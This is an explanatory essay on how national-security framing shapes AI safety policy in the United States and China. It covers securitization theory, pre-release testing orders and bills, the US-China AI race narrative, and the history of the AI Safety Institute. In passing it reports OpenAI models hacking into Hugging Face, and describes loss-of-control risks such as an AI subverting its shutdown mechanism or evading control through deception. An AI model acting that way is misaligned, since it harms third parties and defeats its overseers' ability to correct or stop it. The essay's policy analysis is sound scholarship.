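# National-Security Framing and AI Safety Policy in the United States and China

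## What does it mean to frame AI as a national-security matter?

National-security framing means presenting AI, or a policy on AI, as a matter of protecting the state from serious threats. Officials and companies in both the United States and China do this, often while describing AI as a contest between the two countries. The framing affects AI safety measures, which are rules, tests, institutions and research programmes that aim to prevent serious harm from AI. Such harm includes misuse by people and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

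People can support the same measure for different reasons, and those reasons tend to affect its design. For example, American politicians have defended pre-release testing of frontier models as consumer protection, as defence against an enemy and as protection of humanity.

### One test, three defences

Senator Marsha Blackburn made the consumer case in her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies that sell plane tickets, coffee pots or prescriptions owe their customers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and she wants technology companies to owe the same duty. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, her bill would place it on chatbot developers. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would combine a duty of care with a federal power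 to block a model's release. On this view, an AI model is a product. Civilian regulators and courts normally enforce product duties, mostly in the open, and the duties last as long as companies sell the product.

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rests on the second defence. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing power.

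The White House withheld even its voluntary framework for testing AI models from the public. Officials showed companies the document at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason for the secrecy was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment.

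The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, illustrates the third defence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Among other things, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human control or pose existential threats to humanity, and would draw up options that include nationalization. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

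That bill mixes all three defences. Its list of adverse incidents includes weaponization by a foreign adversary. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal complained of products that are "unsafe for the public" and promised the public information, yet the tests themselves would be classified. A security defence does not always produce a voluntary scheme. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill of November 2026 that would require a 30-day NSA review, with a possible 30-day extension, although a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. There are too few proposals to establish a rule, but the choice of defence seems more closely related to which agency runs the test and who may see the results than to whether developers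 must take it.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

In political science, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitizing actor tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something worth protecting (the referent object), and asks for a measure that ordinary rules would not allow. An essay at E-International Relations explains that presenting an issue as an existential threat is only a "securitizing move", which succeeds when the audience agrees.

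Executive Order 14409 mostly fits the scheme. The president is the securitizing actor. The referent object is the nation, and more concretely its government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities. The threat is an attack on those systems by adversaries or criminals using AI. The audience includes Congress, voters and the AI companies, whose cooperation a voluntary program depends on. The exceptional measure is harder to identify. A secret threshold is unusual for a product test, but a voluntary 30-day inspection is hardly an emergency power.

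A better candidate came the same month, when the government applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Forlini reports that the controls effectively took the models off the market until the company and the government had strengthened their security.

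National-security framing is a way of presenting an issue, and it becomes securitization only if it persuades people to accept measures they would otherwise have resisted. For example, a politician can frame a bill as vital to national security and still fail to win support for it.

Securitization theory does not address whether a threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) state in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal was persuasive. The theory therefore can't be used to judge how dangerous AI is, but it can help in studying what people do once they believe AI is dangerous. Its founders were wary of securitization. They regarded security as a failure of normal politics, and Wæver warned in 1993 that states might exploit it to expand their power.

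Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, objected that the theory focuses too much on dramatic declarations, when much security policy grows out of bureaucratic routine. American AI testing gives them some support. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, when the White House had not finished its framework, and nobody had to declare an emergency first.

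### Threat logic, risk logic and ordinary politics

Security arguments do not always involve an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme that Mark Rhinard and colleagues had applied to climate policy. In threat logic, people name an enemy or an imminent danger and call for urgent, exceptional action. In risk logic, they name possible harms and call for precaution and routine oversight. In ordinary politics, they treat the issue as one more thing to bargain over. The last row of the table below applies the scheme to pre-release testing.

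| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something vital | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem people can measure and adjust |
| What the description justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
| What pre-release testing might look like | A classified check for capabilities an enemy could use | Standing tests, with a margin for error | A testing duty whose costs legislators weigh against its benefits |

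Both kinds of security argument have drawbacks. Threat logic lets officials bypass normal decision-making and sustains a sense of crisis that draws money away from other things. Risk logic can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. Many AI safety measures need neither argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that requiring developers to report training runs and test results would resemble ordinary rules in aviation or pharmaceuticals. But they think securitization would probably be needed before a government could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

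The referent object, the thing to be protected, need not be a state. In macrosecuritization, a term that Buzan and Wæver developed in 2009, it is humanity. In a clear example, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, also put humanity at the centre of their statements but called for prudent international governance, which is closer to risk logic.

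Protecting one state may get in the way of protecting everyone. The political scientist Nathan Sears concluded in 2023 that earlier attempts at macrosecuritization (treating an issue as a threat to all humanity) failed mainly because of great-power rivalry. States that fear each other put their own power first, and with AI they can do so by militarizing it or by taking less care in order to develop it faster. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine an extreme case in which one state attacks another's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive lead.

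But they also give cases where national self-interest happens to serve everybody. If Washington forces AI companies to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) so that China cannot copy them, terrorists cannot steal them so easily either. If a state that fears an attack on itself makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, other countries become safer too. They argue, rightly it seems, that the outcome depends less on whom a policy's backers claim to protect than on how they describe the danger and which measure they choose.

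### What 25 American texts can show

In the same study, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to find out which logic American speakers use. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They tagged passages with 30 codes, some from securitization theory and others added after a first reading.

The code "security" was applied 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. Risk therefore came up about three times as often as threat. "Regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, so these speakers connected rules with risks far more often than with threats.

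Individual documents differ a great deal. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "risk" made up 42.24% of all codings, "regulation" 20.32%, and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up only 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, "militarization" made up 43.7%. Two of the 25 texts contained no security logic at all.

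Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk logic supports more sustainable and cooperative policy than threat logic, and that governments should eventually move AI into ordinary politics.

The counts do not establish that conclusion. The researchers picked the texts by hand, and picked the government ones because they explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. The frequencies therefore describe this collection, not American debate at large. The collection also cannot separate possible causes. A security commission may write about adversaries because that is its job, or the party in power may set the tone. The researchers raise both possibilities and call the evidence on the second inconclusive. Most importantly, the data do not measure how long any policy lasted, so the claim about sustainability comes from theory. Biden's order, the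 study's main example of risk logic, is a counterexample, because Trump revoked it less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. One revocation doesn't refute the theory, but careful, risk-centred language was not enough to save that order.

### Safety and security

English speakers have two words where some languages have one. Safety is the prevention of accidents and harm in general; security is defence against an adversary. Engineers make an aeroplane safe, and guards at the airport keep it secure. (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both.)

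In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and limited its focus to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) compares this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is airworthy. An AI system in charge of a power grid can fail disastrously even if nobody intends harm. Conversely, *Safety is not Enough* (Argüello, 2025) warns that people who think only about faulty systems may overlook what malicious humans can do with working ones.

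The distinction between safety and security is hard to apply to loss of control. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Hugging Face suffered a security breach, but the cause was a safety failure, because no hostile state or criminal had ordered the attack. Testing only for help a model could give an enemy might miss such incidents. According to Axios, the White House framework included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

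Specialists still do not agree on the vocabulary. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists clarifying the language of "AI security" as one of its five priorities for strategy and policy.

### Four effects, and the tests of durability

National-security framing can affect an AI safety measure in several ways, sometimes at once. First, it can bring the measure money and authority. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA's director a new decision-making power, but for funding it only directed budget officials to look for grant programmes with money to spare.

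Framing can also narrow a measure to threats that fit a national-security frame. The compulsory NSA reviews in the House bill would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention loss of control, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines at length, including the case of an AI system that subverts its own shutdown mechanism. Framing can also narrow which models a measure covers. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House framework leaves out open models, which anyone, including an adversary, can download.

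A third effect is that security arguments make developers accept limits they otherwise would not. The export controls on Anthropic's models are the clearest example so far.

Finally, safety can give way to faster development. The race argument holds that a country must not slow or restrict its AI developers because a rival would overtake it. Trump postponed signing his order in May 2026 over worries that it could hinder American competitiveness, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), talk of an arms race is used to justify discarding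 tested safety frameworks, which makes countries less secure as well as less safe. Supporters of the race argument would reply that a rule protects nobody if it lets a hostile power take the lead.

Even a well-funded and demanding measure is of little use if it disappears in a year. Its durability is a matter of whether it survives

- a change of government;
- commercial pressure from companies that lose sales or time;
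- a trade negotiation, in which a restriction becomes something to sell;
- news of a rival's progress, which makes every delay look more expensive.

Legal form affects whether a measure survives a change of president, since a new president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Measures justified by security are most vulnerable when the enemy catches up, because a government that defended a test as a way of staying ahead has given its opponents their best argument for dropping it.

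Keeping a name and an office is not enough for an institution to count as surviving. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, continued to test frontier models and publish information about them after it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the White House curtailed that work in June 2026 but kept the centre open.

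## Where did the American story of an AI race with China come from, and is it accurate?

People who say the United States cannot risk slowing its AI developers are making a claim about China as well as AI. The claim goes back to 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans in technology and defence took notice at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

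In the same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

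### How the story developed

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in China and former head of Google there, popularised the idea of an AI race in his book *AI Superpowers*. Fortune (2018) summarised the book as predicting that China would overtake the United States within a decade and that smaller countries would have to align with one or the other. Lee was not seeking Pentagon contracts, but as an investor in Chinese technology he could also benefit from such a forecast.

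The story became official with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the commission's 2021 warning that America's technological predominance "is under threat". The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. These proposals rest on ordinary concerns about competitiveness. Falling behind in AI would hurt the United States as falling behind in aircraft or computing would, even if nobody ever built AGI.

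Biden's officials went further. In the autumn of 2022, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, singled out advanced computing in a speech. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the speech prepared the way for two years of restrictions on chip sales to China. After ChatGPT came out that November, senior officials grew more worried about AGI in particular, which gave the race a specific goal.

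Three documents from 2024 describe that version of the race. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, claimed that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

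In October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", crediting the idea to a draft from the RAND think tank. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to the chips they need. Authoritarian states could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI.

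In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but it did not get one. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this thinking was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most American policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China, which is closer to what Schmidt's commission had asked for.

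### Why being first would matter

People who want the United States to reach AGI first tend to reason like this:

1. AGI will arrive soon.
2. AI systems will then take over much of AI research, and progress will speed up sharply.
3. The first country to get there will turn its lead into a lasting military and economic advantage.
4. The rival must therefore not be first.

The argument depends mostly on the speed-up in research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has done research that would have taken five years at the old pace. If research doesn't speed up, the leader has only six months' worth of extra research, which is useful but hardly a permanent lead.

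The support for a speed-up in technological progress is mostly expert opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster in the five years after that. Many people have since moved their forecasts earlier, and AI systems already do a good deal of AI engineering. Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement, manufacturing and adoption, which AI may not speed up nearly as much.

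The claim of a lasting advantage is the hardest to test. Some analysts fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those devised by a superintelligence. Others think spies would soon pass the secrets to the other side. Nobody has a superintelligence with which to test these claims, so both sides rely on analogies with earlier weapons.

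Even if the premises are all true, the case for racing also assumes that hurrying does not make matters worse. *The Manhattan Trap* identifies two assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally. But a rational China that expected permanent subordination would have a reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it was finished. The assumptions used to justify the race therefore also make it look more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that the country that finishes first might lose control of its own system, in which case neither country would have won.

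Aschenbrenner answered the worry about control by arguing that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is probably the best argument for combining speed with safety, because a country that is level with its rival has no time to spare. But the plan requires a government willing to give up part of its lead when the lead seems most valuable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in alignment. They also point out that the plan assumes China would wait peacefully while the United States pulled ahead.

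### Trump's different goal

Donald Trump kept the language of a race but changed what counted as winning. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took this as proof that the race was very competitive. Yet several of Trump's officials did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the chips, software and standards that AI systems need.

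These goals lead to opposite decisions about selling advanced chips to China. Each chip sold shortens the American lead, which is a reason to block sales if the aim is to reach AGI first. But sales also tie Chinese customers to American suppliers and take business from Chinese chipmakers, so they serve the aim of spreading American technology. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own chips.

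How a government understands the race also affects how it treats other countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts military victory with economic victory, and likens the economic kind to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A government preparing for a war with AI weapons would restrict sales to third countries, in case they smuggle chips onward or let spies into their data centres, but one seeking market share would want those countries as customers. Biden's administration followed the first approach with a rule limiting access to American technology worldwide, while Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the second by promoting exports.

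Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how national-security experts who supported the older goal were angry when the administration let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume sales of its H20 chip to China. The government later allowed shipments of the more capable H200 under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues think this suggests that the United States itself has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. That is fair if the race is to AGI, but the sales are consistent with wanting the world to run on American chips.

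The change of goal also affects how much room there is for caution. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States can slow down once it is far enough ahead. A contest for market share has no such point, because customers can always switch suppliers. But a country that lost some customers would still be independent, so a short delay for safety testing should be easier to justify. Trump still proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which fits the older goal much better than his own policy.

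### What companies did with the story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how the technology industry used the story. The paper, on which Lu based her Transformer article, follows advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to government, contracts, donations and the careers of officials. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's comments on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every one of the company's policy proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data. Other companies used the story to oppose particular safety bills.

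Companies on opposite sides of an issue have also used the race story. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia wants looser ones and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. If the same story can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it has little effect on policy, and people may be adding it to conclusions they had already reached. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

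The record shows that companies found the story useful and that many had access to officials, but it is weaker evidence about what caused government policy. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, both won large contracts, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But generals have their own reasons to worry about China and might have asked for the money anyway. To separate the companies' influence from the generals' own concerns, one would need cases where officials heard the argument and rejected it, or adopted the policy without hearing it.

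Hashim and Lu both have ties to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. These ties might incline them to dislike an argument that companies use against regulation. But Lu discloses the funding, and much of her criticism is of the foundation's own circle. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and paid for work at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose former staff helped design Biden's chip controls.

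Ó hÉigeartaigh made the wider accusation in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that some of these actors believe the story. It may also be true even if they profit from it, so judging its accuracy requires evidence about China.

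### Is China racing to AGI?

China wants to lead in AI, and its government has said so since 2017. There is much less evidence that China is racing the United States to AGI.

China's broadest statement of national AI strategy is the AI Plus Initiative, which promotes the use of AI across industry. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change, and according to Transformer it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but states only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the endpoint of a race.

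Published plans do not rule out a secret programme, so how the government uses its computers and money is better evidence. A state-led attempt to build AGI in the American way, by training ever larger models, would need an enormous concentration of chips. Lu found no concerted move to centralise computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke likewise saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project, according to their article in The Wire China, apparently from the second half of 2025. They also reported that most influential policy advisers in China did not expect AGI soon.

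Private spending is also lower in China. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers that openly aim to build AGI, raised about $2 billion through funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This compares one company's fundraising with a single investor's stake in another, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

The Chinese government supports open models, which Americans can use too. This may be the most telling evidence that it does not expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest. A government that expected this would have good reason to keep its best work secret, as the nuclear powers did.

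CSET's researchers disagree, maintaining in an undated commentary that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say Beijing is spreading AI through the economy while also pursuing AGI along several paths: large models like those of American companies, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. The commentary was a reply to articles by Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan, which faulted the United States for fixating on AGI and praised China for putting AI to use. Schmidt's criticism of the United States is striking because he had chaired the commission that helped make the race official.

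Chinese scientists and company heads also readily discuss AGI. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected statements from both countries and found scientists at Peking University warning that an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default. So the idea of sudden acceleration is familiar in China. But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how widely Chinese officials hold that view.

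Much of this dispute depends on the difference between a research programme and a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not deny that Chinese scientists study general AI, and CSET does not claim that Beijing has staked its national strategy on developing it before Washington. A country can fund several routes to AGI for decades without hurrying. The title of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests another description. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom Lu quotes, thinks Chinese developers compete over efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants progress in those areas.

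The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence that China's leaders have decided to race. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024), Grace Werner estimated that China was about a year behind on public benchmarks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke later described Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, both from 2024, as matching Western frontier performance. Such estimates depend heavily on which tests are used. A small gap shows that Chinese companies are capable, and it makes China a more serious rival if its leaders ever decide to race.

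Military competition is a separate matter, because armies can use AI that falls far short of AGI. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and argued that the country that integrated new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. He was selling to the Pentagon, so his spending figure deserves caution, but his description of the contest is plausible and doesn't depend on AGI. Beijing's emphasis on practical use would be an advantage in that kind of competition.

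In the most recent assessment, from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limit this claim to what China says and does in public, and they cite one report to the contrary, an October 2025 NBC News story about Chinese talk of superintelligence. Their sources for the claim date from 2025 and the spring of 2026, so it is little evidence of whether Beijing changed its mind in the summer or autumn of 2026, when American developers were reporting much more capable systems.

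### The case that the rivalry is real

China could be a dangerous rival even if everyone who promoted the race did so for money, and there are good reasons to think so that don't depend on the contents of the AI Plus Initiative.

China's restraint may come from scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths: a strong manufacturing base, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. If so, their modest spending reflects what they can afford, and they might want something quite different once they have more chips. In May 2024 the Chinese government announced a $47.5 billion fund for domestic semiconductors, according to Werner. Supporters of the race argument can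 fairly say that the United States should not plan around a shortage that China is spending heavily to end.

China could also gain a great deal of power from AI without reaching AGI first. Its planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, both of which changed which countries were strong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's essay on DeepSeek and export controls, which makes a related point. He thinks that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and could combine them with its large industrial base to take a commanding lead. If he is right, the United States needs better AI than China just to keep up with it overall, whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in superintelligence.

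American companies may also have chosen the wrong route to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western developers have put billions into large language models at the expense of other approaches, and could be slow to change course if those models disappoint. In that case, China's decision to pursue several paths to AGI would look like good planning. No agreement limits either side. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, limited only by money and physics.

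All this is a strong reason to guard American models, watch Chinese laboratories closely and not assume that the present gap will last. It is weaker support for the claim that any American slowdown would give China lasting dominance. That would require China to be close behind, to be pursuing the same goal, and to be able to make a lead of a few months permanent. China may well be close behind, but most of the evidence suggests that it is not pursuing the same goal, and the idea that a short lead could become permanent is a guess about technology that does not exist.

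American policy can affect whether the story is accurate, though. Werner, who believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, warned that Chinese leaders also listen to American speeches about decisive advantage. If they came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have strong reason to start racing, or to try to stop American development by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. There is some anecdotal support for the milder part of this worry. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said at one meeting that the plan made life very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

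## Has security framing brought money and authority to AI safety work in Washington?

The American government office that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities has had three names. The Commerce Department founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, after a presidential order of September 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency known mainly for measurement science and technical standards.

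Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about regulating AI, but both gave this office national-security work. Its budget and powers are therefore a fair test of whether security arguments strengthen AI safety measures.

### Compulsory reports under Biden

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Presidents usually need a statute to impose such a duty on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information about what it can produce. National-security framing therefore provided the order's legal basis as well as some of its language.

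The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such dangers included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception, so its idea of security included loss of control. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hawley and Blumenthal later used the 10²⁶ figure in their bill. Companies above the threshold had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

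The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Trump ended the reporting duty by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In October 2024 Biden also issued a National Security Memorandum that made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. He directed the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behaviour by models acting on their own. The memorandum assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the NSA, and of nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Department of Energy.

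The institute, a small civilian office, also began coordinating much larger security agencies, at least on paper. It set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it still chaired in March 2026, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee. By then its members included the NSA, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

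### How the institute survived

Trump's revocation of the order did not abolish the institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that he would "reform" it into CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role appeared largely unchanged. It would still evaluate models, write guidance, make voluntary agreements with companies and serve as their first point of contact in government.

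Lutnick rejected national security as a reason to regulate AI companies but still used it to justify testing their models. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and in the same statement promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

The security work probably helped the institute survive, since Lutnick chose to keep that part. But Biden had also defended compulsory reporting on security grounds, and Trump ended it on his first day. The clearest difference is that companies could refuse to take part in the institute's tests, so a security justification seems to have protected only the measure that placed little burden on developers.

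The mandate did change. The old institute aimed to develop standards for transparency, robustness and reliability, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also covers foreign models and the hidden backdoors and foreign influence that might come with them.

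Some of the centre's duties have little to do with danger. It must oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties could conflict with its testing work. If its tests showed that frontier models needed stricter rules, other governments could cite the results to support regulations that the centre is supposed to oppose.

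The March 2026 slides list CAISI's five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, making other countries more receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Preventing accidents is not listed separately. The centre's name no longer includes "safety", and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had also removed the word from the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises on measuring AI. The consortium kept groups on bias and on risks and impacts, so some of the older work continued.

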